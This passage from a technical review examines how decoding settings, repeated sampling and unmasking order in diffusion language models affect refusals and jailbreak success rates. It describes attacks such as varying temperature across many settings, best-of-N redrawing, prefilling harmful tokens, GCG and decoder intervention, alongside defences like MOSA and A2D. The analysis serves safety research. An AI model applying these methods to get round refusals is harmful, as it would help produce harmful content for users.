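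Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, so a high temperature also raises the chance of nonsense. A response that turns into gibberish is neither a refusal nor a useful answer, and judges differ in how they score it.

### Forty-nine settings are also forty-nine draws

The best-known paper arguing that sampling settings can break refusals is *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), by Huang, Gupta and colleagues. Their method keeps the harmful request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. It also leaves blank the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator can place before a conversation. Qi and colleagues repeated the method and listed its 49 settings: twenty temperatures from 0.05 to 1, nine values of top-k from 1 to 500, and twenty values of top-p from 0.05 to 1. Each setting produces one response. A scorer picks the most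 harmful of the 49, and the request counts as a success if that response is harmful.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method succeeded for 54.9% of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' usual benchmark, and for 84.3% of those in MaliciousInstruct, which Huang and colleagues used. When Qi and colleagues drew one response per request at their default settings (temperature 0.9, top-p 0.6), the same model gave harmful responses to 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests in one experiment and to none in another.

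It is tempting to credit the settings with the whole rise from 1.5% to 54.9%. But suppose that settings had no effect at all and every draw had a 5% chance of producing a harmful response. Then 49 draws would catch

$$1-0.95^{49}\approx 92\%$$

of requests at least once. A high success rate over the union of 49 settings is therefore compatible with settings that do nothing.

The same calculation puts limits on the HEx-PHI result. If every request had a 1.5% chance of failure per draw, 49 draws would produce at least one harmful response for 52% of requests, close to the measured 54.9%. That is the most repetition could produce from a starting rate of 1.5%. Repetition adds most when all requests carry the same risk, because repeated failures on the same request count only once. If instead 1.5% of requests failed every time and the rest never did, 49 draws would still give 1.5%. So the settings,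 together with anything else that differed between the two tests, contributed between 3 and 53 percentage points.

Repetition probably contributes much less than the 52% ceiling. The default top-p of 0.6 removes every alternative to an opening token that has a probability of 0.6 or more, so repeated draws would often begin with the same refusal. Many of the 49 settings allow openings that the default excludes. However, the blank system prompt may explain part of the rise. Qi and colleagues left it blank in another of their tests because a blank prompt generally raises the attack success rate.

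Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested the method on five open models, using 160 questions of their own and 50 settings per question. Their baseline was one response per question with no attack.

| Model | Baseline | Any of 50 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 95% |
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 72% |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 50% |
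| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 44% |

The baselines are high partly because some of the questions are on topics that models seldom refuse. Across the eight models in the full study, the average baseline was 86% for questions on political activities and 6% for those on hateful or harassing content.

No single setting can succeed on more questions than all 50 combined, so the best one added at most five points to Llama 3.1's baseline. Each of the two rates varied by about four points between runs. For Llama 2, the limit is 41 points. The newer Llama models look far less sensitive to decoding than the older one, even before accounting for repetition.

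The risk also varies widely by question, and the models almost always answer some and almost never answer others. If every question had the same 31% chance of being answered on each draw, 50 draws would get an answer to practically every question. But Llama 2 left 28% of the questions unanswered in all 50 draws, and Llama 3.1 left 56% unanswered.

### Separating the draws from the temperature

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repeating requests without changing the decoding settings. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. None of these requests had succeeded in their main benchmark, which used the same settings. With repetition, a language-model judge found at least one harmful response for half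 of the requests.

The two results don't conflict. If all requests are equally risky, a 50% success rate over 100 draws corresponds to a 0.7% risk per draw. At that risk, a test that draws one response to each of 50 requests has a 71% chance of finding no failures.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 200 as harmful, it has a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this effect, and some of the responses in their experiment were incoherent or unrelated to the request. When they replaced the judge with a keyword check, which counts any response without standard refusal phrases as a success, the success rate rose from 50% to 100%. The 50% figure is good evidence that repetition matters, but its exact value depends heavily on the judge.

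*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) most cleanly separates the effect of temperature from that of the number of responses sampled, because it varies both while leaving the harmful requests unchanged. The table shows the share of requests with at least one response scored as harmful.

| Model | Temperature | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
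| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 8% | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 16% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

With one draw, raising the temperature made neither model more harmful, and greedy decoding was slightly more harmful than sampling. For Llama 3.1, temperature mattered once there were enough draws, but the number of draws mattered more. Going from one draw to 1,000 at a temperature of 0.7 added 49 points, and then raising the temperature to 1 added another ten.

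A simple model of unequal risk helps to explain the pattern. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own failure probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of requests that fail within N draws is then

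$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.12 and β = 0.88, the formula matches the first two values for Llama 3.1 at a temperature of 0.7, which are 12% and 31%. It then predicts 47% for 100 draws and 60% for 1,000, close to the measured 44% and 61%. Equal risk would have given 72% after only ten draws.

At a temperature of 1, the first two values are the same as at 0.7, but the later ones are higher than the formula predicts. This would happen if the higher temperature did not change the average but raised the risk on requests that the model almost always refuses, as it did for request A. Gemma's results at 100 and 1,000 draws differ in the same direction, by three and six points. Two small models are weak evidence for a general rule, but this explanation would account for much of the disagreement between studies, since many of them draw only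 a few responses per request.

The effect grows with temperature only up to a point. In a further test of Llama 3.1, with 1,000 draws and temperatures up to 2, harmfulness was highest at temperatures near 1. Above that, the text became less coherent.

### Does deeper alignment help?

Qi and colleagues attribute the success of the 49-setting test to shallow alignment, meaning that once sampling produces an opening without the usual refusal words, little stops the rest of the response. To fix this, they trained the model on responses that begin as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. They used 256 harmful requests. Half the time the training response was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's original responses, to keep it useful.

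After this training, the 49-setting test succeeded on 11.3% of HEx-PHI requests, down from 54.9%, and on 1.0% of MaliciousInstruct requests, down from 84.3%. Repetition can't explain the improvement because both versions of the model had 49 draws per request. If all requests were equally risky, the success rate per draw would have fallen from 1.6% to 0.24% on HEx-PHI and from 3.7% to 0.02% on MaliciousInstruct.

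A more direct test supports the proposed mechanism. When the experimenters supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8% of the time. With 40 tokens supplied, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. Retraining made the model slightly less useful, lowering its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions from 51.8% to 49.5%.

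This is the best evidence that training can make refusals hold up under different sampling settings, but it concerns one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The protection also weakens with repeated sampling, as would any protection that leaves some risk on each draw. At 0.24% per draw, 1,000 draws would raise the success rate on HEx-PHI from 11% to 91% if all requests were equally risky. The real figure would be lower because some requests are riskier than others, but an operator who runs the model privately can draw as many responses as the hardware allows.

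### Flips across seeds and temperatures

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used in sampling, so running a prompt under several seeds shows how much chance alone affects the result. Larsen used five seeds at each temperature, which makes the temperatures comparable. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one seed led to a different verdict.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
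|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Verdicts clearly became less stable as the temperature rose. Responses did not become more harmful on average, and the share of harmful requests answered in full was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as answers. Higher temperatures also push the chance of answering towards 50%, which could contribute by making a model less likely to answer requests that it usually answers.

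Many of the flips were only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen treated partial answers as refusals, the share of prompts that flipped anywhere in the experiment fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The flips were also concentrated in certain topics. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable by Larsen's measure (fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed), compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. It is debatable whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful in the same way as helping with a crime, and safety training may not give the models a clear rule to follow.

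The flips at a temperature of 0 need another explanation, because greedy decoding makes no random choices. Llama gave identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Rounding differences on the graphics processors are the likely cause. The judge also adds some noise, since it gave different verdicts on identical responses for 9 of the 154 prompts where all five of Qwen 2.5's responses matched.

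Newer models also keep refusing in most samples, but not all. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Qwen 3.8 27B and three sizes of Gemma 4, on 2,650 prompts. They selected the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and drew ten responses to each at a temperature of 2. Text can stay readable at such temperatures because newer truncation rules adapt to how spread out the next-token distribution is. Depending on the model, 84% to 98% of the responses were still coherent refusals, but 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts had a coherent non-refusal among at least one of their ten responses.

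Howard and colleagues started with prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, so the comparison can record only lost refusals. It leaves out any prompt that a model answers under greedy decoding but refuses at a temperature of 2. About half of the full prompt set also consists of requests that a model should answer, such as harmless questions containing alarming words, so some of the lost refusals were mistakes to begin with. The result is still a warning for operators who use high temperatures to get more varied text, because a refusal under greedy decoding can disappear within ten attempts, even in models released in 2026.

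Sensitivity to temperature varies by model family. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in models with additional training. The Llama-based models were always more harmful on average at 0.7, while the Mistral-based ones showed no discernible difference. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) found that attack success rose with temperature in most of the models it covered, but by widely varying amounts.

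The effect can be larger in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *SafeChain* (2025), one safety score for R1-7B, a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 series, fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changes to top-p and top-k had no significant effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern in two models with extra safety training. Their attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes jailbreak attempts, rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8, while top-p and top-k had milder effects. Reasoning models may be more sensitive partly because a long chain of thought gives sampling many more chances to change the course of a response, but neither study tested this.

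### When the request is already an attack

Temperature has less consistent effects on jailbreak attacks than on plain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, mainly at a temperature of 0, and found that the best attacks remained effective at 1. These attacks therefore didn't depend on greedy decoding, but the result doesn't show whether the higher temperature weakened refusals of plain requests.

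*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) found only marginal effects from varying the temperature between 0 and 1.6 in attacks on reasoning models. In many tests, the attacks already succeeded on more than 90% of requests, which left too little room for improvement to reveal much about whether temperature weakens refusals. By the same arithmetic as before, a higher temperature would if anything make a model that complies this often slightly less likely to comply.

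An attack that usually fails is more informative. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on Llama-2-7B with 50 harmful requests. One attack, LAA, succeeded on one request (2%) at a temperature of 0 and on ten (20%) at a temperature of 1. The researchers suggest that LAA relies partly on the randomness of sampling. The success rate of another attack, PAIR, stayed between 0% and 18% with no clear trend.

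The same study shows why the system prompt has to stay fixed in such comparisons. With the temperature at 0 and the text of the LAA attack unchanged, a system prompt that described a conscientious personality and contained nothing about safety raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. That change was three times as large as the one produced by the whole temperature range. As the temperature rose, differences between system prompts shrank under LAA but grew under the third attack, AutoDAN. At a temperature of 0, harmful requests with no attack added succeeded 0% of the time with every system prompt used.

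Published success rates for different attacks are often measured at different temperatures. Park and colleagues note that the original evaluation of LAA used a temperature of 1, that of AutoDAN 0.7 and that of PAIR 0. Ranking the three by their published results therefore partly reflects these differences in temperature. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that most papers neither fix nor report the temperature, so readers often can't check whether results are comparable.

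## What does middle-token alignment assume about the order of generation?

Middle-token alignment assumes that a diffusion language model writes the opening of a response before the middle. If so, an attacker who can only send prompts has little influence over the middle, and a developer can train the model to refuse there. Open diffusion models often write in roughly this order, but the order depends partly on the decoding schedule, which whoever runs the model can change. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) introduced the method as MOSA (Middle-tOken Safety Alignment) and reports no tests of it under other unmasking orders, temperatures or revision rules.

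### Why train the middle of a response?

In a left-to-right model, attackers and defenders both try to control the same few opening tokens. Xie and colleagues argue that a diffusion model gives the defender an advantage because training can reach positions that an attacker can't.

They first tested which positions matter. For 100 harmful questions, they placed a short phrase in LLaDA's otherwise blank response before generation started. At the first position they used a phrase of agreement, and at the 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th position a phrase that continues a set of instructions. GPT-4.1 scored each response for harm from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as a successful attack. The success rate rose as the phrase moved later. With agreement at the start, LLaDA often began to comply but soon went back to refusing. With the later phrases, it sometimes began to refuse, then dropped the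 refusal to fit the text already in place.

The first position was tested with different phrases from the rest, so the difference in results may not be due to position alone. The rise from the 40th position to the 160th is better evidence of position's effect because those tests drew on the same set of phrases.

Xie and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could put such a phrase in the middle of the response by changing only the prompt. They used GCG, an attack that optimises the prompt automatically, on another 100 harmful questions. It succeeded 33% of the time when it targeted the first token and 2% when it targeted the thirtieth. Instructing the model to write a given phrase at a given position in the middle also failed.

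Xie and colleagues attribute this to the order of generation. They gave LLaDA 50 prompts, drawn from a set of harmless instructions and a set of harmful ones, and had it write 128 tokens in 32 steps. The average position of the newly committed tokens rose almost linearly with the step number, and the curves for harmless and harmful prompts were nearly identical. They conclude that the tendency to write in sequence is inherent in the model and independent of the input. They say that two other open diffusion models, Dream 7B and MMaDA, behave the same way, but give no measurements for them. They suggest that training to reduce prediction error favours writing in sequence because a token next to known text is easier to predict than one in the middle of an unknown sequence.

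### How MOSA trains a refusal

MOSA rewards the model for making a refusal likely between the 20th and 60th tokens. Xie and colleagues chose a window late enough to avoid most of an attacker's influence and early enough to cut a harmful response short.

Each training step picks one safe phrase, s⁺, and one harmful phrase, s⁻, from two prepared sets. The algorithm slides each phrase across the window, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens at every placement, and keeps the highest total. The reward is the difference:

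$$R=\max_k\sum_j\log p_\theta\big(s^+_j\text{ at }k+j-1\big)-\max_k\sum_j\log p_\theta\big(s^-_j\text{ at }k+j-1\big)$$

Here k is the starting position and j counts the tokens of the phrase. The full objective subtracts 0.05 times the KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and the original's, which discourages changes to unrelated behaviour. Every safe phrase ends with an end-of-response token, so even if an attacker controls the opening, the response should stop before it becomes very useful.

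Training used 3,000 harmful questions, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors. The reward levelled off at roughly 15 to 18. In natural logarithms, a difference of 15 would make the safe phrase about three million times as probable as the harmful one. But the difference can grow because the safe phrase becomes more likely or because the harmful one becomes less likely.

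Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) point out in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* that MOSA trains the model to produce safe responses from a fully masked start. A left-to-right decoder reaches the window only after committing 19 other tokens, some of which may already be harmful. The trained refusal therefore has to carry over to a partly written response, a condition absent from training.

### Results under the original schedule

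Xie and colleagues compared MOSA with the original model and with a version given the same training on the first tokens instead of the middle ones. They used eight jailbreak attacks, all of which work through the prompt alone, and two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The table shows attack success rates, scored by the researchers' own judge and averaged over the eight attacks.

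| Model and test set | Original | First-token alignment | MOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, AdvBench | 73% | 30% | 7% |
| LLaDA, HarmBench | 74% | 30% | 8% |
| Dream, AdvBench | 64% | 26% | 6% |
| Dream, HarmBench | 64% | 26% | 6% |

The comparison with first-token alignment is the most informative because the two versions differ only in where training placed the reward. MOSA did worst against Avatar and Speakeasy, attacks that hide the intent of a request and succeeded between 8% and 15% of the time on LLaDA. MOSA sometimes blocked an attack because the model began to comply, produced the refusal phrase in the middle, and then failed to continue coherently.

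Ordinary ability declined only slightly. On LLaDA, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.3% on GSM8K's mathematics problems, from 66.4% to 65.9% on a general knowledge test, and from 32.8% to 30.4% on a programming test. These tests don't measure whether the model had started to refuse harmless questions that merely sound alarming, a common side effect of training only on harmful questions.

Xie and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. GCG aimed at the thirtieth token still succeeded less than 4% of the time. When they retargeted three of the eight attacks from the opening to the middle, those attacks succeeded between 3.8% and 5.1% of the time. These tests support the claim that prompt-only attackers gain little from knowing about MOSA, at least under the schedule used.

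There are reasons for caution about the exact figures. Xie and colleagues checked their judge against people on 100 responses and report 92% accuracy, a 12% false positive rate and a 14% false negative rate, but by the usual definitions those error rates would put accuracy between 86% and 88%. The Dream results also need replication. On AdvBench, all 32 figures for the two aligned versions of Dream (eight attacks, two judges) are between 83% and 89% of the matching LLaDA figures. Separate measurements on two models would normally vary more than that. The HarmBench figures do not show this pattern.

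The paper first appeared in 2025, and AAAI published it in March 2026. The published version has the same LLaDA results and claims about generation order, but leaves the Dream results and the check of the judge to the extended version. It adds no test under another schedule.

Yamabe and Sakuma tested MOSA independently and got much weaker results. They trained it on a different dataset and tried it on 100 harmful requests, with 128 tokens generated in 128 steps.

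| Test on LLaDA | What the attacker controls | Original | MOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Prompt | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | Prompt | 44% | 27% |
| Crescendo | Prompt | 81% | 66% |
| ReNeLLM | Prompt | 93% | 78% |
| One harmful token inserted at step 1 | Decoder | 17% | 6% |
| Harmful tokens inserted at step 16 | Decoder | 89% | 80% |
| DiJA | Decoder | 92% | 87% |

MOSA lowered every rate, but attacks that work through the prompt still succeeded far more often than in the original paper. The attacks and training data were different, and the judge was stricter, counting a score of 3 out of 5 as harmful. The schedule may also have differed. Yamabe and Sakuma describe a decoder that chooses positions at random and say they used random masking to train their own defence, but they do not separately state the order for these tests. If they used random order, these results would be the closest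 available evidence about MOSA under another schedule, but they couldn't isolate the effect of order because so much else changed.

### How much of the order comes from the schedule?

An average position that rises with the step number doesn't show that the model prefers to write from left to right, because block decoding would produce nearly the same curve. Suppose a decoder fills 128 positions in blocks of 32, with four tokens per step, and chooses positions inside each block at random. The expected correlation between step number and average position is about 0.97. Xie and colleagues do not report the block length, the temperature or the unmasking rule, so readers can't tell how much of their curve came from the model.

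In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the step at which each position received its token. With blocks of 32, LLaDA filled a 256-token response cleanly from left to right. When they removed the blocks and kept the same confidence-based rule, the order was still broadly left to right, but the decoder left gaps in the second half and filled them much later. They conclude that the block schedule, rather than the confidence rule, enforces the order.

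Dream's order changed even more. Dream has no blocks, and with its default temperature of 0.1 and top-p of 0.9, it wrote approximately from left to right. When He and colleagues set the temperature to zero and removed top-p, the order reversed. The decoder first committed the end-of-text tokens at the far right, then filled the response backwards, leaving room for only three tokens of a truncated answer. These recordings come from a single mathematics problem, so they don't show how often the reversal happens, but they do show that the weights don't fix the order and that a temperature setting can change it.

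Two other papers differ on whether LLaDA or Dream writes more sequentially. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) describes LLaDA as writing almost from left to right, with reversals of only one or two tokens, and Dream as more flexible. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that Dream was generally more sequential than LLaDA on a programming test. Both could be right about the settings and tasks they used, but the disagreement counts against Xie and colleagues' suggestion that sequential writing is a fundamental characteristic of current diffusion models.

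The tendency comes partly from the models themselves. The easiest token to predict is often the one just after known text, as *Lost in Diffusion* also argues. A confidence-based rule will usually pick that token, while a random rule is no more likely to pick it than any other.

Operators change these settings for ordinary reasons. *dOPSD* (2026), a study of training methods, followed LLaDA's recommended settings, using blocks of eight tokens for one mathematics test and a single block for the whole response in a programming test. The table shows how such choices could affect MOSA's window in a 128-token response filled one token at a time.

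| Order | Average step at which the first window token arrives | Average number of the 19 tokens before the window already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 20 | 19 |
| Blocks of 8, random inside each | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| Blocks of 32, random inside each | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Random over the whole response | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Right to left | 69 | 0 |

These figures come from counting positions and involve no model. A confidence-based rule would give a figure between them, depending on the prompt. The training could also change the order, because it makes certain middle tokens more predictable when the request is harmful. Xie and colleagues concluded that the sequential preference survives training, but they based this on the continued failure of GCG and do not report measuring the order again on the trained model.

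### Would a different order help or hurt?

Reaching the middle early would plausibly make MOSA stronger. Training shaped the model's predictions for a blank response, so a decoder that starts in the window would use the predictions that MOSA changed. Once the decoder commits part of a refusal there, every later prediction can depend on it, including predictions for the opening words. The ordinary decoding loop also can't remove the refusal.

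This benefit depends on which part of the window the decoder fills first. The reward counts only the best placement of a phrase. A safe phrase of eight tokens covers about a fifth of the 41 positions, and training may have little effect on the rest. A confidence-based rule would tend to start at the trained positions, but a random rule would usually start elsewhere.

The opposing argument is that left-to-right order protects the middle of a response from attackers. A left-to-right decoder has already fixed 29 tokens when it chooses the thirtieth, and a refusal among them can override whatever the attacker's prompt initially made likely at that position. A decoder that filled the thirtieth position first would have no response tokens to counteract the prompt's influence.

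The GCG experiment gives this argument only partial support. The attack measured its progress by the probability of the target phrase while the whole response was still blank, and it made little progress for the thirtieth token. That difficulty exists before the decoder has chosen any order. Xie and colleagues treat the order as the root cause, but the difficulty and the order could both result from the model's low confidence in predicting distant text. If so, filling the middle first would not make the target phrase likely, and the 2% success rate might rise only a little.

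Tokens after the window may pose a more serious risk. In the experiment with inserted phrases, harm was greatest when the phrase was at the later positions, up to the 160th token, but MOSA trains only the 20th to the 60th. Under left-to-right order, the refusal and its end-of-response token should appear before the decoder gets that far. An order that fills later positions first would remove this protection, because the decoder could write harmful text there before reaching the trained refusal.

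Even so, a right-to-left order would not necessarily raise the attack success rate. In the Dream example, it produced mostly end-of-text tokens, and a three-token response is unlikely to be harmful. An evaluator who saw a lower success rate would need to check whether the model had refused or had stopped working.

Revising committed tokens adds a separate uncertainty. A revision rule could remove a harmful opening once a refusal appears in the middle, but it could also remove the refusal or its end-of-response token if either fits badly with the opening. Xie and colleagues observed that combining a harmful opening with a refusal often produces an incoherent response, the kind of conflict that revision rules are meant to resolve.

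### Who can change the order?

Xie and colleagues defined their attacker as someone who can send unlimited prompts but can't see or change the model's workings. On a hosted service, this attacker normally can't choose the unmasking order, so MOSA's assumption is reasonable in this case as long as the operator keeps the schedule the developers tested.

An operator who runs the weights directly can change the unmasking order, but a malicious one has little need to. Yamabe and Sakuma found that intervening directly in the decoder defeats MOSA in most cases, and someone with the weights could also retrain the model. A guarantee that MOSA works under any unmasking order would not stop such an operator.

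The assumption matters most when an honest operator changes the schedule to improve speed or accuracy. Users who can only send prompts are then using a model that may generate its middle tokens at a different time, so the 2% result no longer describes their chances. This can happen without the operator or the users intending any change to safety.

### Does position matter, or timing?

Later work has mostly tied safety to the early steps and opening positions. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), for example, intervenes only in the first eight steps and the first eight positions, which it describes as the region where safety is most sensitive in LLaDA and Dream. This seems to contradict the claim that middle tokens matter most.

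Much of the conflict disappears once we separate a token's position from when it is generated. Xie and colleagues inserted their phrases before the first step, so the middle tokens were also the earliest. Their result shows that the middle of a response has great influence when it is filled first, but not that it has the same influence when it is generated after an opening, as it would be under the left-to-right order that the rest of their argument relies on.

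Yamabe and Sakuma placed single words halfway through a blank response to one harmful request and measured how likely LLaDA was to produce a standard refusal. Words that suggest an answer is under way lowered that probability substantially, and so did some unrelated words, such as "mountain". In a broader test, placing four tokens from a harmful response at random positions brought the probability close to zero. Generating tokens in a random order could therefore weaken refusals even without an attacker, if one of the first words the model generates is rare in refusals.

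Timing can't explain everything, because the phrases at the 40th and 160th positions were both present from the start, yet the one at the 160th did more harm, possibly because a phrase far into the response implies a longer set of instructions before it. The evidence best fits early commitment being the larger factor, with position having some effect of its own. That would make training on a fixed window fragile, since the schedule determines when the decoder reaches it. Jeung and colleagues avoid this problem in principle with A2D, which trains refusals at randomly masked positions, and they tested it under several generation orders.

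### An experiment that would settle the question

The decisive experiment would run three fixed sets of weights (the original LLaDA, the version with first-token alignment, and MOSA) under several unmasking orders. These should include left to right, right to left, random, confidence-based (with blocks of 8 tokens, blocks of 32, and no blocks), and an order that fills the 20th to 60th tokens first. Response length, number of steps, temperature and judge should stay the same. A smaller set of runs could then vary the temperature and turn revision on.

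The experimenters should test each set of weights on plain harmful requests, the eight original attacks, and GCG aimed at the opening, the thirtieth token and a position beyond the window. They would need to optimise GCG again for each order, because an attack optimised for left-to-right decoding could fail under another order even if that order is unsafe. They should also record when each token in the window is generated, whether the trained refusal appears, and whether the response is coherent.

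If MOSA's advantage over first-token alignment holds under every order, and attacks on the middle still succeed about 2% of the time, the method doesn't depend on the assumption behind it. If those attacks succeed much more often when the decoder fills the middle first, the left-to-right schedule was providing part of the protection. The original test of 100 questions would be slightly too small to show this. Detecting a difference between 2% and 10% success rates with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 140 questions per order.

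## What happens to refusals when the unmasking order changes?

Refusals of plain harmful requests mostly survive a change of unmasking order. In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four open diffusion models under six orders. At a response length of 256 tokens, the models gave harmful responses to at most 4% of such requests under any order. Order mattered more in their other tests, where it affected how often the models gave away private information. When part of the response was already in place, changing the order moved the attack success rate on one model from 34% to 97%. Jeung and colleagues designed A2D to hold under any order. It greatly lowers attack success rates, but they still differ between orders in ways that chance is unlikely to explain.

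### Sampling and learned representations

In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compared how refusals develop under left-to-right and diffusion sampling. They conclude that the sampling strategy plays a central role in safety, separate from that of the model's learned representations, the internal patterns that training leaves in the network. They tracked refusals inside the network using a signal computed from its activations at each step of generation. In harmful responses they found what they call incomplete internal recovery, which can occur without visible signs in the text. A jailbreak detector built on the signal also worked on unfamiliar attacks and added less than a hundredth as much computation as existing defences.

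The conclusion fits the theory, in which one set of probabilities can give different responses under different schedules. But it provides little evidence about the effect of order, because a move from left-to-right to diffusion sampling can also change the number of tokens per step and the context available to the right of each gap. If the comparison uses different models, their training differs too. Isolating the effect of order requires using the same weights and changing only the order.

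### How far into generation does safety training reach?

In the shallow-alignment comparison described earlier, Jeung and colleagues had LLaDA's base version write harmful responses and then revealed each response token by token. Write $c_{k-1}$ for the prompt and the k − 1 tokens already revealed, and $i_k$ for the next position. At each step they measured the divergence between the safety-trained model's prediction and the base model's:

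$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{aligned}}(x_{i_k}\mid c_{k-1})\,\|\,q_{\text{base}}(x_{i_k}\mid c_{k-1})\big)$$

The divergence faded after the first few steps under all three unmasking orders tested, for both LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, a version with further preference training.

The divergence measurement can't show whether refusals depend on the unmasking order, because the experimenters fixed the text in advance and the safety-trained model never had the chance to write a refusal. Two orders could produce the same fall in divergence but very different refusal rates, since the refusal rate depends on what the model itself writes in the first few steps.

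*Beyond Token Positions* addresses the question more directly by separating when a token appears from its position in the response. Before generation began, the experimenters placed a short phrase at different positions in a blank 128-token response, so the phrase always came first in time. They used 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table gives the share of responses judged unsafe.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | Start | One eighth in | One quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
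|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, agreement | 1% | 94% | 72% | 51% | 38% | 30% |
| Dream, agreement | 2% | 74% | 32% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86% | 8% | 17% | 35% | 35% | 42% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66% | 11% | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% |

A phrase that appeared early in decoding could change the outcome even when it was far into the response, but it had the most effect at the start of the response. This is the opposite of the trend that Xie and colleagues used to justify middle-token alignment, although they used different phrases at different positions.

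To test the effect of timing, the experimenters in the same study chose a step, checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any masked position, and committed the word there if it was. In the base models, this made responses safer when done in the first few steps but had little effect after the eighth. In the safety-trained models, the benefit disappeared by about steps 16 to 32.

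A refusal can also fade before the decoder commits it. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a refusal word was the top prediction for at least one of the first 16 positions at some step, but the decoder committed one in only 4.1% of those responses, compared with 98% of safe responses. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21 steps in safe responses and seven in unsafe ones.

Changing the unmasking order may weaken refusals by delaying the positions where refusal words usually appear. LLaDA and Dream most often predict these words in the first 2% to 8% of positions, during the first 8% of steps. In a 128-token response filled one token at a time, a random order has only about an even chance of reaching at least one of the first ten positions within eight steps. A right-to-left order reaches them only after 118 steps. If this delay is enough to weaken refusals, both orders should produce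 harmful responses to plain requests more often.

### Training a model to stop anywhere

A2D trains the model to produce an end-of-sequence token wherever it finds a gap in harmful text. Each training step on harmful text takes a request with a harmful response and masks a random share of the response. The correct answer at every masked position is then the end-of-sequence token (EOS) instead of the original word. With M for the masked positions and $y_{\setminus M}$ for the visible part of the response to request x, the loss is in essence

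$$-\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta\big(\mathrm{EOS}\ \text{at}\ i\mid x,\,y_{\setminus M}\big)$$

The masking ratio varies from almost zero to one, so the network trains on responses that range from nearly complete to nearly blank. Other training examples contain safe responses, including some to harmful requests. On these, the network learns to restore the original words, so that it does not simply learn to stop.

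Jeung and colleagues interpret the result as a classifier built into the model. If h(c) is the model's estimate that the context c is harmful, and g is its ordinary distribution over tokens, then approximately

$$p(\mathrm{EOS}\mid c)=h(c),\qquad p(v\mid c)=\big(1-h(c)\big)\,g(v\mid c)$$

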